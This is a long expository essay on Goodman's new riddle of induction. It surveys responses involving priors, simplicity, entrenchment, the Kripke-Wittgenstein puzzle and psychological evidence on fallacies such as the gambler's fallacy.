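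Sober would accept that past and future emeralds go together if they share a microscopic structure that determines their colour, but he notes that this is an assumption about emeralds nobody has seen. He thinks every answer to the riddle needs some such assumption. He sees no way to assign objective priors by pure reasoning. A ball in an urn can have an objective probability because a chance process put it there, but the law of gravitation was not selected that way. He regards subjective priors as autobiography, since they only report how confident someone is. In his view, no beliefs based only on past experience and pure reason favour green over grue.

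### The requirement of total evidence

Branden Fitelson argued in 2008 that Goodman's argument needs an unstated premise. Goodman goes from a claim about how confirmation theories relate certain sentences to a claim about what an observer has reason to believe. To connect the two, he needs something like the requirement of total evidence, which Carnap endorsed. Under this requirement, we judge how far something supports a hypothesis by taking into account everything the person knows.

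Fitelson compares this to an argument against textbook logic, in which contradictory premises entail every statement. Someone who notices a contradiction in her beliefs should give up one of them rather than conclude that the moon is made of cheese. Critics have taken this to show that textbook logic is wrong, but their argument works only if people should believe whatever follows from what they already believe. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had argued that they need not, because logic is about what follows from what, and deciding what to believe is a different matter. Fitelson thinks a defender of inductive logic can make the same reply.

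Goodman's tie between the green and grue hypotheses depends on counting the examination before t as part of the evidence. Suppose an infallible oracle tells you that a certain emerald is green but not whether anyone examined it before t, and you think the chance that someone did is one half. If all emeralds are green, this one was certain to be green. If all emeralds are grue, it had only a one-half chance of being green, since it would be blue if nobody had examined it before t. The oracle's message therefore favours the green hypothesis by two to one. If the oracle adds that someone did examine the emerald before t, this advantage disappears, because both hypotheses then entail that it is green.

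Fitelson has an independent reason to doubt the requirement that we measure support against everything we know. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit does not quite fit Newton's theory when Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for it. Most people think the orbit supports Einstein's theory. But anyone who already knows about the orbit gives it a probability of 1, and by Bayes's theorem something with a probability of 1 cannot make anything else more probable. If this problem, known as the problem of old evidence, shows that we cannot always follow the requirement, Goodman cannot take it for granted.

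*In Banff* (2007), a blog post about a talk by Fitelson, agrees with his diagnosis but adds that anyone who rejects a principle like this should explain why it seemed plausible. For the emeralds, that explanation may bring the problem back. A jeweller predicting the colour of the next emerald knows that she examined the earlier ones, and it would be odd for her to ignore this. Fitelson can say that the riddle does not refute inductive logic as an account of how evidence and hypotheses are related, but the jeweller still has to make a prediction, and if she uses all her evidence, only her priors favour green. In *Random Emeralds*, Neth quotes Fitelson's own worry that a low prior for the grue hypothesis may look like mere "prejudice".

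### Looking for priors everyone should have

An old proposal is to treat alternatives as equally probable if we have no reason to favour any of them. An example that Putnam used shows why the resulting probabilities depend on how we describe the alternatives. Suppose we know only that a length is between 0 and 1. If we spread the probability evenly over the possible lengths, the chance that the length is under one half is 0.5. But we could also describe the length by its square, which is between 0 and 1 too. The length is under one half exactly when its square is under one quarter, so spreading the probability evenly over the squares gives a chance of 0.25. Someone who knew only the area of a square tile might find the second description more natural, while someone who had measured its side would probably choose the first.

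Neth considers four emeralds, each either green or blue, and treats the five possible totals of green ones, from none to four, as equally probable. The prior probability that all four are green is therefore 1/5. Let "grue" mean green for the first two emeralds and blue for the last two. If the six possible orders of two green and two blue emeralds are also equally probable, the prior probability that all four are grue is 1/5 × 1/6, or 1/30. After two green emeralds, the probability that the third is green is 3/4. But someone who made the same assumptions about grue and its opposite would assign 1/5 to all four being grue and 1/30 to all four being green, and after the same two emeralds would expect the third to be blue.

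We can also base priors on simplicity. In the 1960s the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed measuring a hypothesis's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates its predictions, and halving the prior for every extra binary digit. Suppose that on some machine the program for "always green" has 20 digits and the one for "green until t, then blue" has 35. The green hypothesis then has 2¹⁵ (32,768) times the prior of the grue one.

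These lengths depend on the machine. On a machine with "grue" and "bleen" among its built-in instructions, the grue program could be 15 digits shorter, which would reverse the ratio. Mathematicians have proved that, for any two general-purpose machines, the difference in program length never exceeds a fixed number of digits, because a program of fixed length can make one machine imitate the other. So the choice of machine hardly matters once there is enough evidence to distinguish the hypotheses. But evidence collected before t never distinguishes green from grue, so until then the ratio depends on the machine. We could insist on the simplest machine, but we would need another machine to measure how simple it is. Sober would object even if we could settle on a machine, since he thinks the simplicity of a hypothesis is never in itself a reason to believe it.

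### Emeralds in random order

In a paper forthcoming in the *Philosophical Quarterly*, Neth gives a reason for assigning the grue hypothesis a low prior. If you are about to examine two emeralds in random order, and an angel tells you that one is green and the other is blue, you have no reason to expect the green one first. More generally, if the order is random and an emerald's colour has nothing to do with when you examine it, every arrangement of a given number of green and blue emeralds should be equally probable.

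The grue hypothesis allows only one arrangement of colors, with all the green emeralds before all the blue ones. If you will examine ten emeralds and t falls after the fifth, five green and five blue emeralds can be arranged in 252 ways, so the prior of the grue hypothesis can be at most 1/252. If t still falls after the fifth, the limit is 1/15,504 for twenty emeralds and 1/2,118,760 for fifty. The green hypothesis has no such limit, because emeralds that are all green can be arranged in only one way.

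A grue-speaker could try to reverse this argument by treating every arrangement of grue and bleen emeralds as equally probable. If one emerald is observed before t and another after, "first grue, then bleen" means that both are green, and "first bleen, then grue" means that both are blue. He would therefore have to consider these two outcomes equally probable. But someone who is sure that the order is random may still have reason to think that emeralds are more often blue, so random order does not justify his assumption. Neth concludes that we can break the symmetry between green and grue without relying on the choice of basic words.

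The argument assumes that an emerald's colour is independent of when someone examines it, which could be false. In Neth's example, if green emeralds were lighter than blue ones and so lay nearer the surface, miners would tend to find them first. A grue-speaker could also insist that being grue, not being green, is independent of the time of examination. Neth thinks this is close to believing in magic, since we could then predict from a stone's colour when someone would pick it up. He does not say what justifies our own belief that colour is independent of the time of examination, and suggests that it may have no objective ground. His assumption works much like Jackson's claim that the emeralds would have been green anyway, but it puts an exact limit on the prior.

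### Titelbaum's general result

Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, argues that any account of evidence has to favour some properties over others before the evidence comes in. For example, suppose a language's basic words are "green" and "grue", and the evidence is that the examined emeralds are both green and grue. One hypothesis is that the next emerald is green, and the other is that it is grue. Swapping the two words throughout exchanges the hypotheses but leaves the evidence the same, so a theory that treats all basic words alike must rate the two hypotheses equally.

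Titelbaum proves that we can build such a language for any two hypotheses and any evidence, as long as there are no logical entailments between them. Whatever makes evidence support one such hypothesis over another, whether a formula or an expert's judgment, has to treat some properties as special beforehand. Titelbaum pictures evidence as a circle drawn on a map of all the ways the world could be. The evidence rules out the possibilities outside the circle but does not rank those inside.

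The special properties could be natural properties of the kind Lewis proposed. But observation does not entail which properties are natural, so we have to rely on evidence that favours one list over another without proving it. Titelbaum's result implies that we can do this only if we already treat some properties as special.

He also considers whether a person could adjust her list of special properties and her judgments about evidence to each other until they agree, which is close to Goodman's method. Suppose two people have the same evidence, and their starting lists differ only in that one has "green" where the other has "grue". If they end up with different views about what the evidence supports, the result depends on where they started. If they both end up favouring green, the procedure itself must have been biased towards green.

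Titelbaum recommends giving up the idea that, beyond what logic settles, a body of evidence supports one hypothesis over another regardless of who is considering it. He allows that evidence can support a hypothesis relative to facts about a person, such as the language she grew up with. This is less of a problem for Goodman than for Carnap, because Goodman never claimed that people would reach the same rules from any starting point. But if Titelbaum is right, adjusting rules and judgments to fit each other cannot show a lifelong grue-speaker that he is wrong.

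### Counting changes of mind

Oliver Schulte, a philosopher and computer scientist, tried to avoid priors. In 1999 he proposed judging rules of inference by how well they serve the aims of inquiry. A rule should be certain to reach the truth eventually, and it should change its conclusion as few times as possible before then. Suppose we know that either all emeralds are green, or all are green if examined up to some unknown date and blue if examined afterwards.

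1. One rule is to conclude that all emeralds are green until a blue one turns up, and then to switch to the grue hypothesis with that date. It never needs more than one change.
2. Suppose a different rule projects "grue" for some future date while every emerald so far has been green. If the emeralds stay green for ever, this rule has to switch at some point to "All emeralds are green", or it will never reach the truth.
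3. After that switch a blue emerald could still turn up, and the rule would have to change again.

A rule that is sure to reach the truth and to change its conclusion at most once cannot project "grue" while all the emeralds observed have been green. This holds whichever words we use, since redescribing the emeralds does not alter how often a rule changes its conclusion.

David Chart objected in 2000 that the result depends on which hypotheses are on the list. A grue-speaker might list the grue hypothesis for a particular date t, along with hypotheses that emeralds stop being grue at some time and are bleen from then on. "All emeralds are green" would be on the list too, as the hypothesis that the switch happens exactly at t. For this list, projecting "grue" until a bleen emerald turns up requires at most one change. Someone who began by projecting "green" might have to change when the emeralds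 examined after t turned out blue, and again if later ones were green.

Schulte replied in the same year, in "What to Believe and What to Take Seriously", that his method is meant for drawing conclusions from a given list of hypotheses, and that which hypotheses to consider is a separate question. This is a fair defence of the method, and the argument about changes of mind holds for anyone who shares our list. But a large part of what Goodman wanted explained is why scientists never put "All emeralds are grue" on a list in the first place. The method also concerns the whole course of an inquiry, so it gives no reason to think the next emerald will probably be green. Someone who projects "grue" today, sees a green emerald after midnight and then projects "green" for ever has changed his mind once, as often as Schulte's rule allows.

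## Goodman's own answer from past use

Goodman uses the history of predicates to explain why nobody takes "All emeralds are grue" seriously. In the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he calls a predicate well entrenched if people have often made predictions with it, as they have with "green" but not with "grue". He proposes a rule of induction that compares predicates by how well entrenched they are.

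### The rule since 1973

Early editions of the book had several rules for eliminating bad hypotheses. In 1970 Goodman, Robert Schwartz and Israel Scheffler replaced them with a single rule, which the 1973 edition adopted.

The rule applies to hypotheses that someone could still project, that is, adopt after some of their cases have turned out true and before all have been examined. Goodman calls a hypothesis supported if some of its cases have turned out true, violated if any has turned out false, and exhausted if no unexamined cases are left. Green emeralds support "All emeralds are green", and one blue emerald would violate it. Only hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted are candidates for projection. Two candidates conflict if they make incompatible claims about some actual thing.

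A predicate becomes more entrenched each time someone projects a hypothesis containing it, even if the hypothesis later proves false. Projections of other predicates with the same extension count too, so French speakers who made predictions with "vert" helped to entrench "green". Dorst (2014) emphasises in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that the class of green things becomes entrenched, not the word.

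A predicate can also inherit entrenchment from a "parent", a predicate that applies to classes, including the class of things the first predicate is true of. Goodman's example is "army division", a parent of "soldier in the 26th Division". Even if nobody has made predictions about the 26th Division, people have made many about army divisions. Inherited entrenchment matters only when two predicates have earned about the same amount of entrenchment themselves.

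One hypothesis is better entrenched than another if one of its two predicates is much better entrenched than the corresponding predicate and the other is at least as well entrenched. It overrides a conflicting hypothesis if it is the better entrenched of the two and does not conflict with one that is better entrenched still. The rule sorts hypotheses as follows:

- A hypothesis is projectible if it is a candidate and every candidate that conflicts with it is overridden.
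- It is unprojectible if it is unsupported, violated or exhausted, or if another candidate overrides it.
- It is nonprojectible if it conflicts with another candidate and nothing overrides either of them.

Before t, "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" are both candidates for projection, and they conflict if any emerald is first examined after t. Both use the predicate "emerald", but "green" is much better entrenched than "grue", so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one and makes it unprojectible.

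The third category covers cases like "grund", which applies to green things examined before t and to round things otherwise, and "grare", which has "square" in place of "round". Suppose the emeralds examined so far are green and vary in shape. They are all both grund and grare. "All emeralds are grund" is compatible with "All emeralds are green", because the remaining emeralds could be green and round. The record of "green" therefore does not count against it. But it conflicts with "All emeralds are grare", and neither predicate has a significant record of past use. Both hypotheses are therefore nonprojectible, which seems right, since the evidence gives no reason to expect round emeralds or square ones.

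### Predicates made for each other

The American philosopher Donald Davidson raised a harder kind of case in 1966. An emeruby is an emerald examined before t or a ruby not examined before t. A thing is gred if it is green and examined before t, or red and not examined before t. Both predicates are as artificial as "grue", but if all emeralds are green and all rubies are red, then all emerubies are gred.

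Under the rule, whether "All emerubies are gred" is projectible depends on what else people have examined. If they have examined green emeralds but no rubies, "All emerubies are green" is also a candidate. The two hypotheses conflict about later rubies, and the green one overrides the gred one because "green" is better entrenched than "gred". If people have also examined many red rubies, "All rubies are red" is a candidate too, and it overrides "All emerubies are green" because both its predicates are well entrenched. Nothing then overrides "All emerubies are gred", so it is projectible.

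Davidson concluded that odd predicates can suit each other, so we cannot judge a hypothesis by assessing each of its predicates separately. Goodman denied, with good reason, that the gred hypothesis is lawlike. Every emeruby examined before t is an emerald, and green emeralds are no evidence about the colour of rubies. But the rule still makes the hypothesis projectible, because of rubies that are not emerubies. It can therefore be reasonable to adopt a hypothesis that its own instances do not confirm.

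### Bags of marbles

Some projectible hypotheses deserve more confidence than others, and Goodman explains part of the difference with overhypotheses. Suppose someone draws two red marbles from a new bag, which is weak evidence that all the marbles in the bag are red. If she has emptied other bags from the same stack and found that each held marbles of one colour, the two red marbles are much stronger evidence. If the other bags held mixed colours, the two red marbles show very little. The one-colour bags support the overhypothesis that every bagful in the stack is uniform in colour. Its predicates are parents of those in "All marbles in this bag are red", since "bagful in the stack" applies to the class of marbles in this bag and "uniform in colour" applies to the class of red things.

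Overhypotheses also help with the men in the lecture room. Once one of them turns out to be a third son, the rule alone may not exclude "All men now in this room are third sons", because there may be no better-entrenched hypothesis that conflicts with it. But other audiences are counterexamples to the overhypothesis that the men in any one room have the same number of older brothers, whereas much evidence supports the overhypothesis that samples of any one material are alike in conductivity. Goodman can also explain why evidence about iron does not bear on the objects on a desk. People have often made predictions about materials, but never about classes of things that are either all of one material or all on one desk.

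Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, turned the marbles into a mathematical model of how people might learn overhypotheses. They use the word more loosely than Goodman, for any abstract knowledge that determines which more specific hypotheses a learner considers. Their model has three levels:

1. The lowest level represents the proportion of each colour in each bag.
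2. The middle level has two quantities. β is the average share of each colour across all bags, and α measures how mixed the bags are. If α is small, each bag is nearly all one colour.
3. The top level is a weak expectation about α and β, which the modellers set in advance.

As marbles come in, the model uses Bayes's theorem to revise its estimates at the first two levels together. If we knew α and β, and r of the n marbles drawn from a bag were red, the expected share of red in the bag would be:

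(r + αβ) ÷ (n + α)

To test the model, they adapted a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Richard Nisbett and colleagues. Participants imagined exploring a Pacific island and meeting one member of the Barratos tribe, who was brown and obese. They concluded that almost all Barratos were brown, but estimated that far fewer were obese. Many explained that members of a tribe share a skin colour but differ in weight.

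Kemp and colleagues gave the model data on 20 members from each of 20 tribes. Ten tribes were entirely brown and ten entirely white, while obesity rates ranged from 10 to 40 percent. Given one brown member of a new tribe, the model predicted that 99 percent of the tribe would be brown. A version that could not learn α and β kept their starting values of 1 and ½ and predicted only 75 percent, which is (1 + ½) ÷ (1 + 1). An α of 0.02 would give 1.01 ÷ 1.02, or about 99 percent. The full model also learned that weight varies within tribes, so it needed data on many obese members before it predicted that most of the tribe was obese.

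The model also predicts how best to teach a learner whether bags are uniform. If she will see 64 marbles in all, she learns most by drawing two from each of 32 bags. Drawing 32 from each of two bags teaches her a lot about those bags but little about bags in general. If she draws one from each of 64 bags, she learns nothing about how mixed each bag is.

Kemp and colleagues point out that the top level has to come from somewhere. So does the list of colours. If the modellers had used "grue" and "bleen" in place of "green" and "blue", marbles drawn before t would have taught the model just as firmly that each bag is uniform in those respects. The model shows how someone who already sorts things by colour could learn that bags or tribes are uniform, which is what Goodman's overhypotheses were meant to capture, but it does not explain why she sorts by colour.

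### How new predicates get in

Goodman's rule does not keep new words out of science, because it counts against a new predicate only when a hypothesis containing it conflicts with a better-entrenched candidate. When Marie and Pierre Curie introduced "radioactive" in 1898, nobody had a history of making predictions with it. But the uranium samples that physicists had tested supported "All uranium is radioactive" and violated "No uranium is radioactive", so no rival hypothesis in established words had the same evidence behind it.

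"Radioactive" also has a grue-like rival, which applies to radioactive things examined before t and to non-radioactive things otherwise. The two predicates are equally new, so neither has more earned entrenchment, but "radioactive" inherits more because it has a better-entrenched parent. That parent, "alike in whether they give off rays", applies to the class of radioactive things but not to the rival's class, and physicists had already relied on likenesses of this kind in studying light. A new word for a familiar class is entrenched even more easily, because it shares the old word's whole record.

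The rule favours the old hypothesis when an old and a new one conflict and fit the evidence equally well. Newton's and Einstein's formulas for the energy of a moving body agree almost exactly at low speeds. For someone who had measured only slow bodies, Newton's would override Einstein's until measurements of very fast particles contradicted Newton's. This may often be sensible, but Einstein could also argue that his mechanics agreed with the accepted theory of electricity and light. The rule gives no weight to such arguments, because it depends only on how often people have projected the predicates. Goodman's chapter has the modest title "Prospects for a Theory of Projection", and it seems fair to treat the rule as part of a theory of good induction rather than all of it.

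### Whether the right predicates are entrenched by luck

It may seem extraordinarily lucky that people happened to entrench "green", which gives good predictions, and not "grue". Goodman replies that "the well entrenched predicates have thereby become the right ones". He thinks people first projected some predicates and not others, and the distinction between valid and invalid projections comes from this habit. In a later paper he spoke of "chance choices sanctified by habit".

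The reply removes the luck only if a "right" predicate is one that gives valid predictions in Goodman's sense. If it must give true predictions, the question remains, because the past use of "green" does not make the first emerald examined after t any more likely to be green. Goodman would say that this question demands foresight that nobody has, which was also his response to Hume's problem.

He also denied that an inborn sense of similarity, such as Quine proposed, explains which predicates became entrenched. For our minds to select certain classes, he argued, those classes would need a shared feature for the mind to respond to. If we could state that feature, it would define projectibility without mentioning history. This seems too strong as an argument about psychology, since people often respond to features that nobody can yet state. But it shows why he thought psychology could not replace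 his rule.

*Formalism, Foundations, and Forecast* criticises the appeal to entrenchment as arbitrary and says that it only postpones the problem. Its abstract argues that Goodman cannot meet the objections he raised against logical empiricists such as Carnap and Hempel. He had objected that they could not say which predictions are sound. His own rule does give a definite answer about green and grue, which theirs did not. The charge of arbitrariness is harder to dismiss, because people have long made bad predictions with some predicates. Astrologers have projected "born under Aries" for some two thousand years, and their failures have entrenched it along with any successes. Goodman can reply that the evidence violates most of their hypotheses. But when a doctor finds that her first three patients with a new disease were all born under Aries, that predicate is better entrenched than it deserves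 to be. To discount the pattern, she would have to rely on overhypotheses about star signs, which have done badly.

Dorst raises a further difficulty by applying the rule to itself. The claim that well-entrenched hypotheses are projectible has a grue-like rival, on which they are projectible until t and unprojectible afterwards. Every case so far fits both claims. Goodman could prefer the first because "projectible" is better entrenched, but then he would be using the rule to defend itself. Dorst does not consider this fatal. Goodman never offered a proof that the rule will keep working, and without one he is no worse off than defenders of other rules of induction.

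### Counterexamples to the definitions

Other critics accepted entrenchment for the sake of argument and attacked the details. Howard Kahane, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965), offered counterexamples to the theory as a whole and to particular parts of it. Andrzej Zabludowski published a series of attacks between 1974 and 1982, and Goodman and Joseph Ullian wrote a series of replies, including "Projectibility Unscathed".

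Critics can object here that a single conflict can suspend an entire hypothesis. Suppose all examined ravens are black and all examined Arctic animals are white. The hypotheses "All ravens are black" and "All Arctic animals are white" conflict if there is an unexamined raven in the Arctic. If their predicates are about equally well entrenched, neither hypothesis overrides the other, so both are nonprojectible. But uncertainty about Arctic ravens is no reason to stop expecting the ravens in London to be black.

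A defender can adopt the narrower hypothesis "All ravens outside the Arctic are black", which does not conflict with the claim about Arctic animals. It gives sensible predictions for London and none for the Arctic. But finding it takes some ingenuity, and a critic who can keep producing well-entrenched rivals will force the defender to keep narrowing the hypothesis.

A strange hypothesis built from familiar words does not by itself defeat the rule. "Green if examined before t and otherwise blue" contains only common words, but its extension is the class of grue things, which people have not projected. Critics therefore need rivals whose complete predicates have a good record or that escape the comparison of past use in some other way. *A Query on Entrenchment* (Creath 1978) acknowledges that Goodman and his associates had defended the theory ingeniously against many varied attacks, then raises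 a further obstacle to its use. The counterexamples seem to threaten particular definitions of conflict and overriding more than the idea that past use matters. Still, a rule that needs this much repair is a less convincing codification of a practice that most people find easy.

Counting the projections of every predicate with the same extension is also difficult in practice, because we usually need an induction to know whether two predicates have the same extension. Biologists may think that every animal with a heart has kidneys, and vice versa, but they have not examined every animal. If they are wrong, they have been counting past projections of one class toward the entrenchment of another. Goodman can let people use their best current judgment, but then entrenchment is itself partly a product of induction.

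### Other communities

In a community that had always projected "grue", "All emeralds are grue" would override "All emeralds are green". The same prediction would then be valid for us and invalid for them. Goodman could accept this, because a valid prediction need not be true. When someone digs up the first emerald after t, at most one community will have predicted its colour correctly, but both may have reasoned properly by their own standards.

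Goodman's answer is less clear when two communities meet. We might discover a far larger population that has projected "grue" for longer than we have projected "green". If their projections count, "All emeralds are green" becomes unprojectible for us, although we have learned nothing new about emeralds. If only our own projections count, we need a way to decide who belongs to our community. French and English speakers presumably belong to one community because they make much the same predictions. But if communities are groups that agree in their inductions, the rule cannot settle a disagreement between communities, and Goodman has no other standard to offer.

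### What past speakers were projecting

Entrenchment depends on which classes people projected in the past, so to judge it we have to know what those people meant by their words. Dorst argues that Goodman's reasoning makes their meaning as doubtful as the colour of future emeralds.

Dorst starts from another of Goodman's remarks about Barker and Achinstein's colour cards, that black and white cross-hatching could represent all grue things. This would be an unusual way to represent a colour, but anyone who objects on that ground is appealing to custom, and might as well appeal directly to the custom of using "green". Dorst thinks Goodman would say the same about any other test, since people could always reinterpret the words we use to state it. Jackson's counterfactuals, for instance, depend on which possible situations we count as similar.

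Dorst then applies this reasoning to entrenchment. Everything speakers called "green" before t was both green and grue, so pointing at examples cannot show which class they meant. They could have said they meant things of the same colour, but we could reinterpret "same colour" as a grue-speaker would. Goodman cannot appeal to shared human tendencies either, given what he said about the inborn sense of similarity. So it seems we cannot know whether our ancestors entrenched green or grue.

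This is close to Kripke's puzzle about quaddition in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant quaddition, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, you should answer 5 to keep to your past meaning.

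You might reply that you learned a rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. The sceptic says that by "count" you meant "quount", which matches counting except that it gives 5 for a heap made by joining two heaps when one of them has 57 or more marbles. He can reinterpret any rule you give in this way, because you have used its words or signs only finitely often. Kripke found no fact about a person that would answer the sceptic, and he noted that "grue" could be used in the same way. Hacking recounts in *On Kripke's and Goodman's Uses of 'Grue'* that the sceptic would then ask who is to say that you did not mean grue by "green", so that you should now call the sky green and not the grass.

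Goodman could appeal to his own past use, since he at least knows what he meant. Kripke's puzzle targets this reply. Dorst adds that if green and grue shared every feature except their history of use, nothing would make it true that a person had used one and not the other, so they would not differ in history either.

Goodman has a reasonable answer to part of this. He says early in his book that every explanation has to take something as understood, and he could take it as understood that English speakers mean green by "green". Dorst objects that it is strange to set aside doubts about words but not doubts about emeralds, because both come from the same argument. But Goodman needs to claim only that no feature other than their history of use separates projectible predicates from the rest. He can accept that green and grue differ in other ways, since they have different members if anyone first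 examines a green or blue thing after t. Dorst himself doubts that Goodman's arguments establish the stronger claim that the two are alike in every respect.

Even so, something has to make it the case that people meant green, and any answer creates a problem for the theory. Lewis would say that they meant green because green is the more natural property. If he is right, naturalness already separates green from grue, and the record of past use may not be needed. Dorst makes the point more generally, since any fact that answers Kripke's sceptic about "green" will also distinguish the two predicates. Goodman could still say that this fact only fixes what people meant, and that their habits determine which meanings are fit for prediction. Some philosophers now think Goodman's and Kripke's puzzles need a common solution, along with a third, Putnam's argument that we could reassign what all our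 words refer to without changing which sentences are true.

### The rule as a case of mutual adjustment

In working on the rule, Goodman mostly followed the method he had described. He started with judgments about particular predicates and proposed rules that fitted them. When particular cases caused trouble, he and his colleagues changed the rules, but they rarely changed the judgments. It is hard to find an induction people were confident about that Goodman persuaded them to give up, the way biologists persuaded people to stop calling whales fish.

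Accepted practice also enters the theory twice. It provides the judgments that the rule has to fit, and the rule itself sorts hypotheses by what people have projected. A rule like this will tend to agree with the habits of whoever uses it. Grue-speakers who applied it to their own history would find that it fitted their inductions about as well as it fits ours. The rule's agreement with our judgments about emeralds is therefore weaker evidence for it than it first appears. Cases where people's judgments conflict with the record of past projections are harder tests.

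## The objection from how people reason

Goodman's method starts from the inferences people accept, and people accept some bad ones. The philosopher Stephen Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett built an objection on this in *Justification and the Psychology of Human Reasoning* (1980). If a rule is justified because it agrees with the inferences a person makes and accepts on reflection, then a fallacy is justified for anyone who regularly commits it and endorses the rule behind it. Stich and Nisbett thought that many people do both. They also thought that many people would reject some valid rules, so a rule can be justified without this agreement.

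### Three bad rules

A roulette player who keeps losing on one number may go on betting on it because he thinks each miss makes the number more likely to come up next. This is the gambler's fallacy, since on a fair wheel the chance is the same on every spin.

Some people have endorsed this rule in print, including Henry Coppée, a former professor of philosophy at the University of Pennsylvania. He wrote in the 1874 edition of his *Elements of Logic* that if one face of a die fails to appear in very many throws, "the chances of its coming up are stronger and stronger". Coppée may have confused two probabilities. Before anyone throws the die, the chance of at least one six in twenty throws is about 97 percent. But if the first nineteen throws produce no six, the chance of a six on the last throw is still 1 in 6.

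Another bad rule ignores what statisticians call regression to the mean. When fathers are taller than 94 percent of men and mothers are taller than 94 percent of women, their children will on average be tall for their sex, but less so than the parents, because part of the parents' height comes from things they don't pass on, such as good food in childhood. If the parents are 11 centimetres above average and the children inherit three quarters of that, the children will be about 8 centimetres above average. Most people expect the children to be, on average, about as tall for their sex as their parents. In 1973 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that most of their subjects made no allowance for regression in a wide range of predictions, and that the rules the subjects gave to explain their predictions ignored it too.

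The last case concerns quack medicine. Aunt Maude's backache disappears after three months with Dr. Snapbone, and Uncle Rupert concludes that the treatment works. He doesn't know how many people recover without it. But psychologists found that many subjects ignored this information even when they had it. They saw figures like these:

| | Cured | Not cured | Cure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 581 | 83 | 581 ÷ 664 = 87.5% |
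| Untreated | 287 | 41 | 287 ÷ 328 = 87.5% |

The treatment made no difference, yet many subjects thought it helped. Some pointed to the 581 cures, and others noted that far more treated people had recovered than had not. These subjects were prepared to endorse the rule that if B often follows A, B is more likely when A has happened than when it has not. This rule leaves out the untreated patients, so it would still imply that the treatment was effective even if 320 of those 328 patients (about 98 percent) had recovered.

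### What the experiments measured

Stich and Nisbett admit that some of their cases rest on anecdote and on guesses about what better studies would find. Their evidence for the gambler's fallacy is a familiar type of story and the passage from Coppée. For regression and the treatment table, psychologists had recorded both the inferences people made and the rules they gave for them. The inferences matched the rules, but Goodman also asked that each be adjusted to the other, and it was largely conjecture that bad rules would survive that process.

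*Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich 1985) describes a better test, from the psychologists Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird's work on deduction. The psychologists showed people four cards, each with one half covered, and asked which ones must be uncovered to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. The visible halves were, in order, a left half with a circle, a left half without one, a right half with a circle, and a right half without one. The answer is the first and last cards, since only they could break the rule. Of 128 university students, five got it right. Most of the others chose the first and third cards, or only the first.

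The experimenters then uncovered the first and last cards for some people who had chosen only the first. Both had a circle under the cover, so the last card had a circle on the left and none on the right. Many people agreed that this card made the rule false but still insisted that they had needed to see only the first, which conflicted with what they had just admitted.

People do much better when the material is familiar. When the rule was that a sealed envelope must have a fivepenny stamp, 22 of 24 people chose the right envelopes to turn over. Someone who solves the envelope problem but fails the card problem accepts an inference in one case and rejects its counterpart in the other. Goodman's method is meant for conflicts like this, but it can resolve them only if the person notices that the two problems have the same form.

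### Whether teaching would remove the errors

A defender of Goodman can say that bad rules are not in stable agreement with people's practice, because a good teacher could show people that these rules conflict with their other beliefs. Stich and Nisbett had themselves done this with people who accepted the gambler's fallacy, by asking them whether earlier throws of a die affect later ones. People usually said no, could not explain how the chances would then change, and became willing to give up the fallacy.

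But Stich and Nisbett also made a few people start to doubt the correct view, by arguing that a fair coin must give about as many heads as tails in the long run, so tails have to catch up after a run of heads. They stopped there for moral reasons. They concluded that a skilled teacher could lead many people to accept either rule, and doubted that a valid rule has any advantage over a bad one that sounds plausible.

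Some listeners find the two arguments equally persuasive, but one is better. Suppose a coin lands heads ten times in a row, and the next 990 tosses give 495 heads and 495 tails. That makes 505 heads in 1,000 tosses, or 50.5 percent. Anyone who accepts the arithmetic can see that the share of heads gets close to half without tails catching up.

The rule that ignores regression also leads to a contradiction when people apply it consistently. Suppose pupils take two similar exams and, as the rule implies, those with any given mark on the first average that same mark on the second, though individuals move up or down. The second set of marks must then be more spread out than the first. But applying the rule backwards, from the second exam to the first, implies that the first set is more spread out than the second, and both can't be true. A person who worked this out would have to change the rule.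 So the defender is right that people would give up some bad rules if they reflected enough, though this doesn't show that most people would ever reflect that much.

Training does help. In 1986 Geoffrey Fong, David Krantz and Nisbett reported a telephone survey of students in an introductory statistics course. The callers presented it as a survey about sport, with no hint of the course, and included a problem about regression: why does the best new player in a baseball league usually do worse the next year? Near the start of the course, 16 percent of the students gave a statistical explanation, such as that an exceptional first season is partly luck. Near the end, 37 percent of another group did, a real improvement, though most still did not apply the idea.

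Studies of the gambler's fallacy since then have mostly looked at what people do. Rachel Croson and James Sundali (2005) used 18 hours of video from roulette tables in a Nevada casino. After an outcome such as red had come up at least six times in a row, 85 percent of bets on such outcomes were against the streak. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016) found that American asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to turn down an applicant if they had granted the previous case, though the order of cases should make no difference. The pattern was weaker in more experienced judges. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue think the judges underestimate how often several good cases come in a row by chance. Judges would probably not endorse the rule that one refugee's claim is weaker because the last one's was strong. People can therefore reason fallaciously in practice even though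 the rule they follow is not in reflective equilibrium for them.

On the other hand, careful attention to experience can reinforce the fallacy. Joshua Miller and Adam Sanjurjo drew attention to a surprising fact about short runs of tosses. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin three times and notes what share of the tosses that come straight after a head are heads. Six of the eight possible sequences have such a toss:

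- HHH: 1
- HHT: 1/2
- HTH: 0
- HTT: 0
- THH: 1
- THT: 0

The average of these shares is 5/12, or about 42 percent. Someone who repeated this game many times and averaged the results would think that heads become less likely after a head. The mistake is to weight every sequence equally, although some contain two tosses that follow a head. Counting all the tosses that follow a head gives four heads out of eight. A conscientious gambler could easily miss this and find that his rule fitted both his intuitions and his records.

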